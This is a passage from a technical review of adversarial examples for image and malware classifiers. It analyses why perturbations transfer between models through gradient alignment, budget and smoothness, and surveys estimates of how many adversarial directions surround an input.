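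They tested this on classifiers that distinguish 8s from 9s in MNIST, including SVMs, logistic regression and small neural networks. The source and target models trained on separate sets of 5,900 images each. When two models had better aligned gradients, the best perturbations for each were more similar, and a transferred attack of length 1 caused an error rate closer to that of a direct attack. Both correlations were statistically significant, and experiments on DREBIN confirmed the main findings.

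Gradient size and regularisation also affected transfer. Among models of the same type, less regularised targets had larger gradients and were easier to fool. Strongly regularised sources produced perturbations that transferred better on average, even when the sources were trained on only a fifth of the data. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to these models' smoother loss, which changes less from one training set to another.

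Attacks also transferred to random forests, which have no useful gradient to align with. A random forest combines many decision trees, which compare individual pixels with fixed thresholds. One tree labelled a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Because an ℓ2 attack changes almost every pixel slightly, it is likely to push some pixel across a threshold on every path through a tree. On DREBIN, where the attack could change only a few features, the forests were much harder to fool.

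These results are compatible with those from ImageNet. Demontis and colleagues show that, at a given perturbation budget, attacks transfer more between models whose gradients are better aligned. Liu and colleagues show that attacks can still transfer between models with poorly aligned gradients when the budget is large. For linear models, the required budget can be calculated.

### The alignment that transfer requires

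Suppose two linear models both have their boundary at distance ρ from an input. Let ĝₛ and ĝₜ be their gradients scaled to length 1, and let c = ĝₛ·ĝₜ. A perturbation r fools a model if its component along that model's gradient is at least ρ.

An attacker who follows the source's gradient uses r = εĝₛ, whose component along the target's gradient is εc. The attack transfers if

εc ≥ ρ.

With the earlier values of ε = 5 and ρ = 0.75, an alignment of 0.15, or an angle of about 81 degrees, is enough for the attack to transfer. That is only about four times the chance alignment on MNIST, which is about 0.036.

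Now suppose the attacker spreads k perpendicular directions evenly around the source's gradient, as GAAS does, so that their average cosine with the target's gradient is c/√k. A step of length ε along the average direction reaches the target's boundary if εc/√k ≥ ρ, or

k ≤ c²(ε/ρ)².

Individual directions vary around this average, so at the limit, perturbations along some directions cross the boundary and others fall short. An attacker who knows nothing else about the target can't tell which directions will cross it.

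A third calculation gives the number of perpendicular directions that are adversarial for both models, whether or not the attacker could find them. Each such direction must have a cosine of at least ρ/ε with both gradients, and so a dot product of at least 2ρ/ε with their sum, ĝₛ + ĝₜ. The squared length of this sum is 2 + 2c. By Bessel's inequality, the squared dot products of k perpendicular unit vectors with the sum can't add up to more than that, so k(2ρ/ε)² ≤ 2 + 2c, or

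k ≤ ((1 + c)/2)(ε/ρ)².

The directions reach this limit when they are spread evenly around ĝₛ + ĝₜ and are all perpendicular to ĝₛ − ĝₜ. This is possible as long as k is less than d, because the sum and the difference are perpendicular to each other. Every direction then has the same cosine, √((1 + c)/(2k)), with both gradients.

The table applies the three formulas to ε = 5 and ρ = 0.75, rounding down.

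| Alignment c | Source's gradient transfers | Transferring directions spread around the source's gradient | Directions adversarial for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0 | 22 |
| 0.036 (chance) | No | 0 | 23 |
| 0.15 | Just | 1 | 25 |
| 0.5 | Yes | 11 | 33 |
| 1 | Yes | 44 | 44 |

Two models with perpendicular gradients share 22 mutually perpendicular adversarial directions, half as many as either model has alone. However, an attacker who spreads directions around the source's gradient can't expect any of them to transfer. As with the overlapping cones described earlier, the intersection is large, but the attacker can't find it using the source model alone. Changing c affects transfer much more than it affects the size of the intersection.

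### The same arithmetic on ImageNet

The large perturbations of Liu and colleagues had an ℓ2 length of about 23 × √150,528, or 8,900. Earlier estimates for ImageNet networks of that period put the nearest boundary roughly 50 to 150 away on the same scale. To satisfy the condition εc ≥ ρ, these perturbations need an alignment of only 0.006 to 0.017, and the measured average alignments were 0.01 to 0.04. The small perturbations, about 470 to 600 long, need an alignment of 0.08 to 0.32. All the measured averages were below that range, and these perturbations hardly transferred.

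The gradients were also more closely related than "orthogonal" suggests. The cosine between random directions in this space is typically 0.0026 in magnitude and is as often negative as positive, so its average over 100 photographs would be almost zero. The measured averages of 0.01 to 0.04 mean that the networks' gradients share a small but consistent component.

The arithmetic also helps to explain why attacks computed on several models transfer better. If n gradients have equal length and each pair has a cosine of c, their average has a cosine of

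c√n/√(1 + (n − 1)c)

with the gradient of a further model that has the same cosine with each of them. For four models and c = 0.02, this is 0.039, so averaging nearly doubles the alignment. Liu and colleagues optimised perturbations on four networks at once and fooled the fifth on 94 to 100% of photographs, with a smaller size of about 17. Targeted attacks also began to transfer, with success rates of 11 to 46% at a size of about 30.

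They suggest that a single gradient step works less well on an ensemble because the ensemble's gradient is almost perpendicular to each member's. This doesn't follow from the members' gradients being perpendicular to one another, since the average of four perpendicular gradients of equal length has a cosine of 0.5 with each. The ensemble's gradient could be nearly perpendicular to some members' gradients only if other members' gradients were much larger.

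Zeng, Gao and colleagues (*Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information*, 2023) increased gradient alignment without changing either model. They moved an image in 20 random directions to the source model's decision boundary and averaged the gradients there. The average cosine between gradients from the ImageNet networks Inception v3 and Inception v4 rose from 0.016 to 0.023. The ℓ∞ distance to the target's boundary, measured along the signs of the source's gradient, fell from 39.6 to 21.2. Adding the method to a standard iterated attack raised its success rate on Inception v4 from 50.6% to 88.9%.

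Because the models stayed the same, a difference in the target's robustness can't explain the improvement. But the distance fell by 47%. If the boundary were flat and the cosine applied directly, a 44% rise in alignment would shorten it by only about 30%. Zeng and colleagues also measured the target's gradient at its own boundary rather than at the original image, so the two cosines aren't strictly comparable.

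### Where the linear account fails

Some of the ImageNet results don't fit a linear model. Random noise of length 8,900 typically has a component of only about 23 along a given gradient. If the boundary were flat and at least 50 away, the noise should cross it on at most 2% of images, but it fooled the networks on 14 to 33%. Curved boundaries could account for the difference, as could the hundreds of other classes whose boundaries the noise might cross.

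The reversed gradient is a more serious problem. In a linear model, a step against the loss gradient moves the input further from the boundary. But when Liu and colleagues moved the anemone fish image against VGG-16's gradient, it left the correct region at a much shorter distance than in the random direction. Along another gradient, ResNet-152's label switched repeatedly between right and wrong, so the perturbation lengths that caused an error formed four separate intervals. At these distances, the gradient at the original image poorly predicts the network's output.

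Attacks that fit the source model more closely can also transfer less well. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) compared attacks on two Inception v3 networks with different random starting weights, and suggested that the more reliably a method fools the source, the less well it transfers. The one-step attack was the least likely to fool the source.

Hsain et al. (2026), *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, found a similar pattern with targets that don't learn their own features. They used VGG16 to perturb CIFAR-10 images, then tested the images on classifiers whose only input was a summary of the edge directions in each part of the image. Accuracy fell by 16.6 to 59.1% of its original value, and the one-step attack did more damage than PGD to every classical classifier. They attribute this to PGD relying more on details specific to VGG16. However, they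 trained the classifiers on the clean versions of the same images, so some of the lost accuracy may reflect memorisation.

### Smoothness

For any differentiable loss, the increase caused by a perturbation r equals the average of r·gₜ along the straight path from x to x + r. A transferred perturbation that raises the target's loss must therefore align with the target's gradient gₜ on average along that path. This is true by definition, so it does not explain transfer on its own. For gradient alignment to explain transfer, the gradients at the original image must predict that average. How well they do depends on how much the target's gradient changes along the path.

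*TRS* (2021), named after its defence, Transferability Reduced Smooth training, makes this precise. It calls a model β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. Over a step of length ε, the loss can then differ from the linear prediction by at most βε²/2. If ρ is the boundary distance that the linear prediction gives, a step along the source's gradient is certain to transfer when

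c ≥ ρ/ε + βε/(2‖gₜ‖),

and certain to fail when c is below ρ/ε − βε/(2‖gₜ‖). With ρ/ε = 0.15 and a smoothness term of 0.1, transfer is certain above an alignment of 0.25 and impossible below 0.05. If the smoothness term exceeds 0.15, even perpendicular gradients can't rule out transfer. A smoother target therefore doesn't always transfer more or less, but its alignment with the source becomes a better predictor.

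The theorems in *TRS* combine the same two quantities into limits on the probability of transfer. The upper limit depends on S, the highest cosine between the models' gradients at any input, through the term

εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)),

where B is the greatest length of either gradient. Turning parallel gradients perpendicular reduces the bracket from 2 to 1.71, which has the same effect on this term as shortening the gradients by 15%. The square root is the highest cosine that one direction can have with both gradients at once, so the limit concerns the intersection and ignores how hard it is to find.

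The lower limit contains √(2 − 2S), where S is now the lowest cosine at any input. In practice, the limit can exceed zero only if that cosine is above 0.5, so it gives no guarantee for networks like those of Liu and colleagues. Neither limit strictly covers the networks in the experiments, because a ReLU network's gradient can jump and so has no finite β.

The experiments are more informative, and compare TRS training with the 2019 diversity training described earlier. Diversity training only reduces the alignment between the gradients of an ensemble's members, while TRS training also penalises long gradients near each training image. The table shows the share of test images that each ensemble still classified correctly when attackers transferred perturbations from ordinary ensembles.

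| Images and largest change per pixel | Ordinary training | Lower alignment only | TRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.8% | 96.8% | 97.2% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 0.0% | 29.1% | 96.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.0% | 4.6% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 10.0% | 74.6% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.02 | 0.1% | 58.9% | 76.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.04 | 0.0% | 22.0% | 55.0% |

Lower alignment was almost as effective as TRS against the smallest perturbations but lost most of its benefit as the budget grew. This follows from the linear condition, because a larger ε makes up for a smaller c. TRS might do better at large budgets because of smoothness, but shorter gradients also tend to move the boundary further from the input, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Maps of the networks' decision boundaries suggest that diversity training may also have made them less smooth.

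*TRS* also reports that an ensemble trained only for low gradient alignment classified no CIFAR-10 images correctly under a direct PGD attack with changes of up to 0.01, compared with 50.5% for full TRS. The paper treats this as evidence that perpendicular gradients don't prevent transfer, but it shows only that shared adversarial perturbations exist, which is a weaker finding than transfer from one member to another. A direct attacker can see every member and search for a perturbation that fools them all. With n perpendicular gradients, a step at an equal angle to each has a cosine of 1/√n with each, so the attacker needs a perturbation only √n times as large as for a single member.

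### Same mistakes and different mistakes

Aligned loss gradients make two models likely to abandon the correct label together, but the models can still choose different wrong labels. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient is

∇J = Σ pⱼ(∇zⱼ − ∇z_y), summed over every wrong class j,

where pⱼ is the probability the model gives to class j, zⱼ is that class's score and z_y is the correct class's score. Two models can agree that a perturbation lowers z_y without agreeing on which other score it raises most.

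Models agree on the wrong label more often than chance would suggest. Liu and colleagues attacked VGG-16 and looked at photographs that two networks both misclassified. The networks gave the same wrong label, out of 999 possible, for 13 to 40% of these photographs. Some of this agreement arises because certain labels are common for perturbed images in general. VGG-16 labelled 15% of them as jigsaw puzzles, for instance, and GoogLeNet 7%. But if the two networks' labels had been independent, their most common wrong labels would have produced only about 2% agreement, and the actual figure for this pair was 17%.

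Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2023) studied this distinction directly in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They found that a fooled target usually makes the same mistake as the source, although they call the share of different mistakes "non-trivial". They argue that non-robust features can explain both kinds of mistake, which supports the data view but doesn't exclude the others. Their datasets have only ten classes each, so two models choosing wrong labels at random would agree in 11% of cases.

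An attacker with access to several models can choose which ones to fool. *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?* (2020) describes attacks on four classifiers with the same architecture and training data. For each of 25 images, the researchers fooled each of the 15 possible groups of classifiers while the rest stayed correct. They concluded that the classifiers might rely on very different features.

In the linear model, an attacker can fool one model without changing another's score by removing the part of the perturbation that lies along the second model's gradient. The shortest such perturbation has length ρ/√(1 − c²), which is only 1% longer than an ordinary attack at c = 0.15 and 2.3 times as long at c = 0.9. Selective attacks are therefore possible with fairly small perturbations even when the models' gradients are closely aligned. Their existence shows only that the models' adversarial directions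 don't coincide completely, and an ordinary attack on one model could still transfer to the others.

### Shared weaknesses among robust systems

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that training for robustness can make defended systems vulnerable to the same perturbations, even though it also moves the boundary away from the input, which could be expected to make transfer harder. They tested adversarially trained classifiers, systems that try to clean an image before classifying it, and models that answer questions about images. Attacks transferred within each group, although the researchers deliberately used a simple version of PGD and gave the attacker no access to the target.

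Attacks could transfer between robust classifiers even when their architectures differed, but transfer could be weak between a robust and an ordinary network with the same architecture. Some defences have no usable gradient, so Wang and colleagues also developed maps of how sensitive a system is to perturbations. They found that the maps of defences in the same group were aligned.

The smoothness condition may explain this. Adversarial training tends to flatten the loss around each image, so the gradient predicts changes in the loss reliably over a longer distance. If robust networks also learn similar features, their gradients should be better aligned, and a perturbation strong enough to fool one should often fool another. TRS also makes networks smooth but reduces the alignment between their gradients, and its ensembles resisted transferred attacks. Smoothness would then increase transfer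 between networks with aligned gradients and reduce it between networks with perpendicular ones.

Transfer rates were highest between the image-cleaning systems. With changes of at most 4/255 per pixel, attacks computed through one cleaning method succeeded against others 80.4% of the time on average. But all of these systems passed the cleaned image to the same classifier, so the source and target shared much of their computation. Wang and colleagues point out that attacks computed through weak cleaning methods transferred poorly to stronger ones, so a shared classifier isn't sufficient for transfer. It could still account for a large part of the 80.4%, and a system with its own classifier might be safer.

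They also warn that attacks at the common limit of 16/255 may succeed by damaging the image generally rather than by exploiting shared adversarial directions. This is a greater concern for the 2016 ImageNet results, where the root mean square change was 23, above the maximum of 16 possible under that limit. Random noise of the same size did much less harm, but it is a weak control for a perturbation with visible structure.

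### Separating alignment, overshoot and smoothness

A laboratory experiment could vary the three factors independently, because the researchers would have access to the target. For each image, they would first measure the distance ρ to the target's boundary along its own gradient. They would then construct directions with a chosen alignment,

u = cĝₜ + √(1 − c²)h,

where h is the part of the source's gradient perpendicular to the target's, scaled to length 1. Using the same h throughout would change the alignment while keeping the rest of the source's contribution fixed. Setting the length of each perturbation to a fixed multiple of ρ would control how far it overshoots.

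Researchers could vary smoothness by replacing the target's ReLUs with a rounded version with adjustable sharpness, then retraining until accuracy matched the original's. This would probably change the boundary distance too, but expressing every length as a multiple of ρ would correct for that.

If alignment and overshoot are enough to explain transfer, success rates for all targets should fall on a single curve when plotted against εc/ρ, with a sharp rise near 1. If smoothness matters separately, the rise should be more gradual for less smooth targets, with some attacks succeeding at ratios well below 1 and others failing at ratios well above it.

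Two controls would test whether the perturbation r fools the target through general damage to the image. The first is the reversed perturbation, −r, which should fail if gradient alignment causes the transfer. The second is a perturbation of the same length computed for a different image, which has the same kind of visible structure but no particular relation to the gradient at the original image. If either control fooled the target nearly as often as r, the gradients at the original image would explain little of the transfer for perturbations of that length.

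## How many adversarial directions surround an input?

For a single flat boundary, the number of perpendicular adversarial directions depends only on how far the budget exceeds the boundary distance. Real boundaries bend, and every image has several wrong classes around it, so researchers have to search for the directions in a trained network. Paiton and colleagues ran such a search, then measured the boundary's curvature and its distance from the input in the regions between the directions they found.

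### A greedy search

Their method finds one perturbation at a time. The first is the shortest it can find that makes the network mislabel the image. The second is the shortest that does so while staying perpendicular to the first, the third is perpendicular to both, and so on. Every perturbation must also keep all pixels between 0 and 1. Among the perturbations r that meet these conditions, the search minimises

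1/J(x + r, y) + λ‖r‖,

where J is the loss and λ is a weight that the program tunes as it runs. The first term favours confident mistakes and the second favours short perturbations. The optimiser can miss a shorter solution, so each length is an upper limit on the distance to the boundary in the directions still available.

This search is stricter than GAAS. With two classes and a flat boundary, an exact greedy search stops after one direction at any budget, as the second-order search by Tramèr and colleagues did on a nearly linear network. With ten classes and a linear classifier, the correct class has nine flat boundaries with the others. If we ignore pixel limits, each new perturbation is a combination of the nine directions perpendicular to those boundaries, so the search finds at most nine. Finding dozens of directions with a greedy search is therefore evidence of nonlinearity, while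 a high GAAS count is not.

### Fifty directions on CIFAR-10

Paiton and colleagues searched for adversarial directions around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all of which the networks classified correctly. They tested ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They found 50 perpendicular directions for every image, which was the limit they had set, so the true number could be much higher.

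The figure of 50 was obtained with no limit on perturbation length except the pixel range. A long enough step in almost any direction may reach some wrong class, so the lengths matter more than the count. The table shows the accuracy of the two ResNet-50s under perturbations of a given length along the first or tenth direction.

| Length (ℓ2) | Ordinary, first direction | Ordinary, tenth direction | Adversarially trained, first direction | Adversarially trained, tenth direction |
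|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% (ninth) |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

The percentages match each network's accuracy on clean images (95.25% for the ordinary network and 90.83% for the adversarially trained one) multiplied by the share of the 100 images that kept their correct label. Dividing them by clean accuracy therefore gives the number of images that kept their label. At a length of 0.25, the first direction fooled the ordinary network on 98 of the 100 images, and the tenth fooled it on 89. At 0.5, all 100 images had at least ten perpendicular adversarial directions. For the adversarially trained network at 0.5, the first direction worked on 28 images and the tenth on 4.

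The distance to the boundary grows slowly from one direction to the next. For the ordinary network, the median length of both the first and the tenth perturbation lies between 0.1 and 0.25. For the adversarially trained network, the median is between 0.5 and 1 for the first and between 1 and 2 for the tenth. Adversarial training seems to have moved the boundary outward in all of these directions. That would lower the number of adversarial directions at any fixed perturbation budget, even if the boundary kept the same shape.

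These lengths also rule out a single flat boundary for many images. On at least 43 of the 100, the first perturbation had to be longer than 0.1, but the tenth needed no more than 0.25. If one flat boundary caused all ten mistakes, each direction would have a cosine of more than 0.4 with the shortest route to the boundary. The ten squared cosines would then add up to more than 1.6, but the sum can't exceed 1 for perpendicular directions. This argument assumes that the lengths increase from each direction to the next and that the first length is close to the true boundary distance. Either several wrong classes lie nearby or the boundary curves toward the image. The search found several wrong classes around most images, and for eight of the ten image classes, adversarial training spread the mistakes more evenly among those wrong classes.

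The perturbations for the ordinary network also became noticeable to people only beyond the 50th direction. Those for the adversarially trained network became noticeable at around the 20th, and some of them changed the image in meaningful ways. For instance, pictures of ships that the network classified as cars had gained wheel-like shapes.

The two ordinary networks had similar boundary distances despite their different designs. Training method affected the distances much more. The similarity is relevant to transfer but doesn't demonstrate it, because two networks can have boundaries at the same distance from an image in entirely different directions.

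### Fewer directions on MNIST

On MNIST, the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of 500 test images. The boundary was also further away, and its distance grew faster from one direction to the next. A perturbation of length 2 reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 1.8% along the first direction, but only to 93.6% along the tenth. Even a perturbation of length 4 along the tenth direction left accuracy at 32.7%.

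Paiton and colleagues suspect that the search had difficulty because MNIST pixels lie so close to the limits of the valid range, and the geometry supports this. A fully black pixel can only become brighter, so if two perturbations both change it, the pixel adds a positive amount to their dot product. The same is true of a fully white pixel, which can only become darker. If every pixel were black or white, two valid perturbations could be perpendicular only if they changed entirely different pixels. Grey pixels relax this restriction, but most of an MNIST image is black background. The low count therefore partly reflects the pixel limits and does not show that MNIST networks are safer in most directions.

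The count was similar across five training runs that started from different random weights. For any one image, the lengths also varied less between runs than between images, so the small number isn't specific to one network.

### What lies between the directions

Even if 50 directions are each adversarial, mixtures of them may not be. The misclassified regions could be narrow spikes that each reach toward the image along one direction, with the boundary far away in all others. To check, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions from the span of the perturbations and searched along each for the boundary. They repeated this for subspaces of increasing dimension, up to 50.

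The distances increased smoothly with dimension, most steeply over the first few dimensions, and varied little between directions. In most cases the boundary was not much further away between the axes than along them, although two-dimensional slices show some exceptions. For one image, repeating the sampling with different random numbers changed the mean distance by less than 1%. These results are evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in narrow spikes or are isolated points.

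However, the sampled distances leave out some directions, because Paiton and colleagues recorded a distance only if the boundary point was a valid image. This was the case for at least 40% of the sampled directions in the ordinary network and at least 60% in the adversarially trained one. In the remaining directions, the boundary may have been much further away, so it is close in a large share of the subspace but not all of it. Some missing directions are expected, since half of all directions lead away from a flat boundary. On MNIST, about 90% of directions in a six-dimensional subspace of the ordinary network reached the boundary only outside the valid range.

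### How the boundary curves

The boundary between the correct class i and a wrong class j is the set of inputs where the difference between their scores, F = fᵢ − fⱼ, is zero. At each point on the boundary, the gradient of F is perpendicular to it. Where the boundary curves, the gradient's direction changes as the point moves along it. The shape operator, s, is a matrix that gives the rate of this change for movement in any direction along the boundary. Its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures, which all equal 1/R on a sphere of radius R.

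A CIFAR-10 boundary has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point. To measure only the curvature inside a chosen subspace, Paiton and colleagues compute

P s Pᵀ,

where the rows of P are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. They trained these networks with a smooth activation function, because ReLU networks have no usable second derivatives.

They measured curvature around 50 images, at ten boundary points each. Positive curvature means the boundary bends around the image, and negative curvature means the region of the wrong class bulges toward the image. Every boundary point had curvatures of both signs, and in the ordinary networks the average tended to be negative. The boundary curved more within the adversarial subspaces than within random ones, and adversarial training made it flatter, especially in the adversarial subspaces. The results on MNIST were largely similar.

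The amount of curvature needed to produce nearby perpendicular directions is considerable. Suppose the boundary is a circle of radius R around the image's side of the plane, and the image is at distance ρ from its nearest point. A step perpendicular to the shortest route reaches the circle after a distance t, where

R = (t² + ρ²)/(2ρ).

If t is 2.5 times ρ, the radius is only about 3.6 times ρ. An ordinary network's decision boundary can't bend this sharply around an image in most directions, because its average curvature tends to be negative. The network's 50 directions are more likely to come from a limited number of positively curved directions and the boundaries of other wrong classes.

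The negative average is compatible with the finding that universal perturbations follow positively curved directions, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues selected the directions with the highest average curvature. A few strongly positive values can coexist with thousands of slightly negative ones.

Paiton and colleagues also argue that earlier formulas for boundary curvature are wrong. They tested the formulas on spheres, whose curvature is known. For a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, their own formula was correct to within rounding error, while the average error was about 150 for a formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis and 0.1 for one by Poole and colleagues from 2016. The error of 0.1 comes from an extra value and isn't a real failure of Poole's formula. The formula returns ten values for a surface that has only nine curvatures, and the extra one is a zero for the direction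 perpendicular to the surface. Nine correct values and one that is wrong by 1 give an average error of exactly 0.1, and the errors reported for the other spheres fit the same pattern. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' evidence for shared curved directions doesn't depend on the thesis formula alone, since random vectors from their subspace fooled a network on nearly 85% of images.

### What clipping does to the GAAS count

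Paiton and colleagues' most serious criticism of GAAS is that its perturbations are not exactly perpendicular after clipping. Tramèr and colleagues constructed perpendicular perturbations, added them to an MNIST image and then clipped the result, setting pixels below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1, which changes the perturbations' directions. When Paiton and colleagues reconstructed the procedure on 100 MNIST images, no pair of clipped perturbations was exactly perpendicular.

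Clipping pixels to their valid range can make perpendicular perturbations no longer perpendicular. For example, in an image of two black pixels, the perturbations (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but the second would make one pixel darker than black. Clipping changes it to (1, 0), which is at 45 degrees to (1, 1).

To estimate roughly how large the effect could be in a whole image, suppose every pixel starts fully black or fully white and each perturbation makes random-looking changes to all of them. Clipping removes about half of the changes. Two perpendicular perturbations end up about 71 degrees apart, and a perturbation of length 5 shrinks to about 3.5. The remaining changes all push pixels away from their limits, so the clipped perturbations also share a component, a loss of contrast of about 0.07 per pixel. Real digits contain some grey, which weakens the effect.

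The clipped perturbations are probably still linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. But this is a weak property, because any small ball of misclassified images contains as many linearly independent perturbations as there are pixels, even though they all point in nearly the same direction. The GAAS derivation requires the directions to be perpendicular, and this requirement ties the count to the ratio of budget to boundary distance. Without it, the average of 44 is not a count of perpendicular directions, and the often-quoted 25 is not the dimension of a shared subspace in the sense used in the derivation.

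Clipping doesn't affect the observations themselves, because Tramèr and colleagues tested the clipped images. More than half of the distinct perturbations that fooled one fully connected network also fooled the other, and random mixtures fooled the two networks at the reported rates. The fully connected pair still differs from the convolutional pair, although clipping may have affected the two pairs differently. The counts for the DREBIN apps don't have this problem, since each perturbation flips a separate group of features. On ImageNet, clipping should matter less because the changes were at most 16/256 per pixel and fewer pixels in a photograph are that close to a limit.

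Paiton and colleagues enforce the pixel limits during the search, so their directions are both valid and perpendicular. This corrects the count for single networks, but they did not test whether the directions transfer, so their study cannot replace the figure of 25. Applying each of the 50 perturbations found on the ResNet-50 to the WideResNet would be an easy way to get a replacement. The number that fooled both networks would be the first count of shared directions on CIFAR-10 in which every direction is valid and perpendicular to the others.

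### Random subspaces

Another way to measure how exposed an input is is to restrict the attacker to a random subspace of m dimensions and measure how much the distance to the decision boundary increases. This method doesn't require a search for separate adversarial directions.

For a flat boundary, the answer follows from a short derivation. Let n be the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary, so that a perturbation r reaches it when r·n = ρ. If r has to stay in the subspace, only the part of n that lies in the subspace contributes to this dot product. Call that part p. The shortest perturbation then runs along p and has length ρ/‖p‖. To find the typical length of p, choose axes so that the first m of them span the subspace. The squares of n's d coordinates add up to 1, and because the subspace is random, each has the same average, 1/d. The squared length of p is therefore m/d on average,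 and the distance to the boundary within the subspace is about

ρ√(d/m).

CIFAR-10 images have d = 3,072 dimensions. An attacker restricted to a random subspace of m = 30 dimensions, about 1% of the total, needs a perturbation about √(3,072/30), or 10, times as long as the shortest one. This factor typically varies by about 13% between subspaces. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* shows that, for an individual input, a random subspace contains a direction whose cosine with the gradient is at least √(m/d) − t, with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−t²d/2). Setting t to 0.05 gives a cosine of at least 0.049 with a probability of about 96%. If the boundary is flat, the attacker will therefore almost always succeed with a perturbation 21 times as long as the shortest.

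Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the same law holds for curved boundaries if their curvature is small enough. They measure curvature by the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary and touches it at a given point, and they use the point where this ball is smallest. The condition is strict, since for 30 dimensions on CIFAR-10, with the theorem's failure parameter δ at 0.05, the ball's radius must be at least about 1,300 times the boundary distance.

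They then tested the law on LeNet networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on two ImageNet networks, VGG-F and VGG-19. For each of 1,000 images per network, they drew a random subspace, found the shortest adversarial perturbation inside it and divided its length by that of the shortest one overall. When the subspace had a quarter of the input dimensions, the average ratio was within 1% of the prediction for all four networks. When it had a hundredth of the dimensions, the law predicted a ratio of 10, and the measured averages were between 10.4 and 11.0.

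The law works surprisingly well, given that the boundaries probably violate the theorem's condition. A boundary that curves enough to supply a perpendicular adversarial direction at 2.5ρ has a radius of curvature of about 3.6ρ there, not 1,300ρ. Paiton and colleagues found that boundaries curve less in random subspaces than in adversarial ones. This could explain the law's accuracy, because a random subspace mostly misses the directions in which the boundaries bend sharply.

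The subspace doesn't have to be completely random for such an attack to work. Fawzi and colleagues demonstrated this by restricting the perturbation to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", placed at random positions and sizes in a photograph. The input space had 228 times as many dimensions as this subspace. The resulting pattern of faint words changed the network's label without visibly changing the photograph.

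### From distance to success rate

The trade-off that Godfrey and colleagues found between budget and dimensions extends this law to other norms and to the attack's success rate. Their effective budget, ε(m/d)^(1/q) with 1/p + 1/q = 1, also follows from a flat boundary. If the attacker can change only some of the coordinates, the distance to the boundary under an ℓp budget is

|w·x + b| / ‖w′‖_q,

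where w′ contains only the weights of the coordinates the attacker can change. The q-norm of w′ is the qth root of the sum of the weights' absolute values, each raised to the power q. A random selection of m coordinates contains on average m/d of the full sum, and taking the qth root gives the factor (m/d)^(1/q).

Godfrey and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by attacking a ResNet-50 on 10,000 photographs, drawing a new set of coordinates for each one. They plotted success rate against budget, with a separate curve for each number of dimensions. The curves were far apart, but almost coincided once the team multiplied each budget by the factor in the formula. The same happened with a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a small convolutional network on MNIST, under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets. On MNIST they also used subspaces not aligned with the pixels and got similar results under ℓ2.

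The law lets a tester predict the risk from an attacker with partial access. If a system takes in 500 sensor readings and an attacker controls 50 of them, the attacker needs a budget about 3.2 times as large under ℓ2, or 10 times as large under ℓ∞, to match the success rate of an attacker who controls all 500. The law fits less well under ℓ1, because the best ℓ1 attack on a linear model changes only the coordinate with the largest weight. Success therefore depends on whether the attacker controls a coordinate with a very large weight.

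These results would hold even if an input had only one separate adversarial direction, so they don't show that it has many. The derivation uses only one vector, n, and an attack in a random subspace succeeds because n has a small component in that subspace. A two-class linear classifier follows the law exactly, although a greedy search would find just one direction. Random subspaces thus measure how easily an attacker can find part of the best direction, while the greedy search measures what is left after removing the best directions.

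A well-chosen subspace can be far smaller than a random one. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* showed this with a subspace of seven dimensions. The directions in that subspace do not depend on the image's label. They are the directions along which the network amplifies small changes, and they only approximately match the direction to the nearest decision boundary.

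### Local intrinsic dimensionality

A third approach estimates dimension from the distances between images. In a space of m dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows in proportion to rᵐ. If doubling the distance takes in eight times as many neighbours, the local dimension is 3. Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, applies this idea at a single point. Given the distances r₁, …, rₙ from an image to its n nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the estimate is

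LID = −[(1/n) Σ ln(rᵢ/rₙ)]⁻¹.

If most neighbours are almost as far away as the last one, the logarithms are close to zero and the estimate is high.

*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* estimated local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) from the activations in each layer of a network. LID was higher for adversarial images than for normal or noisy ones, most clearly in the last layers. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on these values had an AUC of 98.9% against a strong optimisation attack, which is the probability that it ranks a random adversarial image above a random harmless one. For the fast gradient method, the AUC was 82.4%. The paper also tested a version of the optimisation attack modified to keep LID low, which failed on at least 95.7% of images.

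The LID calculation uses only normal images as neighbours, so a high value means that an adversarial image sits at an unusual place among them, for example between two classes. Despite its name, LID does not measure the dimension of the adversarial region, or in how many directions the network would make the same mistake.

The detector also proved less general than the first results suggested. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (2018) reported that it performed poorly when attacks aimed for mistakes of varying confidence, and that it was ineffective against adversarial images computed on a different network. If LID reflected a property of the adversarial region that models share, the detector should have recognised these transferred examples.

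### Comparing the estimates

Published estimates of the size of the adversarial region range from a few dimensions to almost the whole input space. The table lists what each estimate measures, including the earlier one of how widely a class region spreads.

| Quantity measured | Network and images | Budget | Number | What the number depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
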